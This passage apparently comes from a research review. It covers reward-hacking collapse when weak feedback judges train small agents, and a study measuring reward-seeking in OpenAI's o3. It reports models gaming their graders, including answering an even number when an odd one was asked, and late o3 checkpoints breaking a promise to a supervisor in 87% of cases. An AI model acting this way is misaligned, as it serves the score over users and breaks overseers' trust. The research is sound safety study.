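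Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied how such mistakes affect a model that keeps learning for weeks. The main experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 shopping tasks and a simulated customer reacted. Each night the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year, with several kinds of judge.

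When the judge used the shop's true score, the model rose from 13 points out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, it reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. A version that was also given the customer's words declined similarly and had not recovered after a year.

Kongsilp then built a separate judge that read only the request and the customer's reaction, not the result, and that stayed fixed while the shopping model learned. An early version worked reasonably well with customers who reacted bluntly. The next version faced more realistic customers, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night.

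Each of those three had trained on between one and three polite goodbyes that the judge mistook for success. In one, the model had bought nothing, and the judge gave the top score to the customer's reply, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The model had so few other training examples that a single bad one could dominate the night's training, and it soon almost stopped buying.

The last version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if it is, rates how favorable the verdict is. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for trying and moving on without comment don't count as clear verdicts, so the model learns nothing from them.

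| How the judge read recorded reactions | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Took goodbyes and polite complaints for success | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Recognised plain acceptance as success | 70% | 59% |

The extra question therefore prevented most of the dangerous errors but also discarded more real approval. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new judge, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing the old one fail, and its training guide included a goodbye almost identical to the one above.

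With this judge, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true score. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite goodbye. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons came from failed attempts.

Kongsilp doesn't know why they faded. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 under the true score, but some earlier lives had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Training a model on two lessons a day chosen by the true score would show whether having so few lessons caused the fading. OpenClaw-RL's tests stopped once the assistant had satisfied a user three times in a row, so they couldn't have detected a decline like this.

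Even a judge that reads a customer's reactions perfectly can't learn from them what the customer doesn't know. In another experiment, the models handled customer-service requests in τ²-bench, where the customer can't see the company's database. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not done so. The judge correctly read these reactions as satisfied, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted had failed.

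The larger of two models trained this way, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23 percent of test tasks before training and 4 percent after 30 days. Bad lessons were probably not the only reason, because the same model fell to 13 percent when it learned only from attempts that had truly succeeded. About three quarters of those successes were on airline tasks, and the model got worse at other tasks.

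All the customers were simulated and the models were very small, so the effects may differ in size for larger assistants with real users. Hidden results would still be a problem, since even a more capable judge would see only what the customer wrote.

### When the model follows its grader

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a score even when the judge reads every reply correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from an OpenAI model that had been through extensive reinforcement learning. A user asked it for a random odd number, but stray text in the request described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

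Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking for this behaviour, in which the model acts on its view of what its grader rewards. It is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the user wants, because the model gives the same answers whichever one it follows. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore set up cases where the two differed.

Two copies of a model were trained on invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded code in style A and users preferred style B. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used style A 70 percent of the time and the second used it 30 percent, the 40-percentage-point gap would measure how far the model sided with the grader. The documents have to include both preferences, because a model told only about the grader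 might assume that users want the same thing.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap changed much less. The trend was clear in some tests but weak or mixed in others.

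The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leaders wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leaders wanted the task finished |
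|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often in the 87 percent condition as it had before seeing any documents. So learning that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty barely changed its behaviour while it believed the grader wanted the task finished. The same sensitivity to the grader made it much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but that honesty might not last if it thought nobody was grading it.

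Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but on three of four tests it failed to show that a model trained to please users favoured them over the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader at the start.

These results suggest that adding advice to a score may not be enough to make a model follow the person. A hint can give the model accurate information about what a user wants, while the score rewards whatever the judge accepts. In OpenClaw-RL, one judge produces both from the same reply, so they will usually agree, and a model could treat hints only as clues to what scores well. For example, an assistant that has learned to put "well done!" in every comment satisfies the judge whether or not the teacher would approve.

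There is no direct evidence that this happens in OpenClaw-RL. Højmark and colleagues did not study training with hints, and o3's training run was far larger than a few dozen sessions with a personal assistant. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to find out. They could train one assistant with scores alone and another with scores and hints, then teach copies of each that the user and the judge want opposite things. If hints help a model learn what the user wants, the assistant trained with them should side with the user more often.
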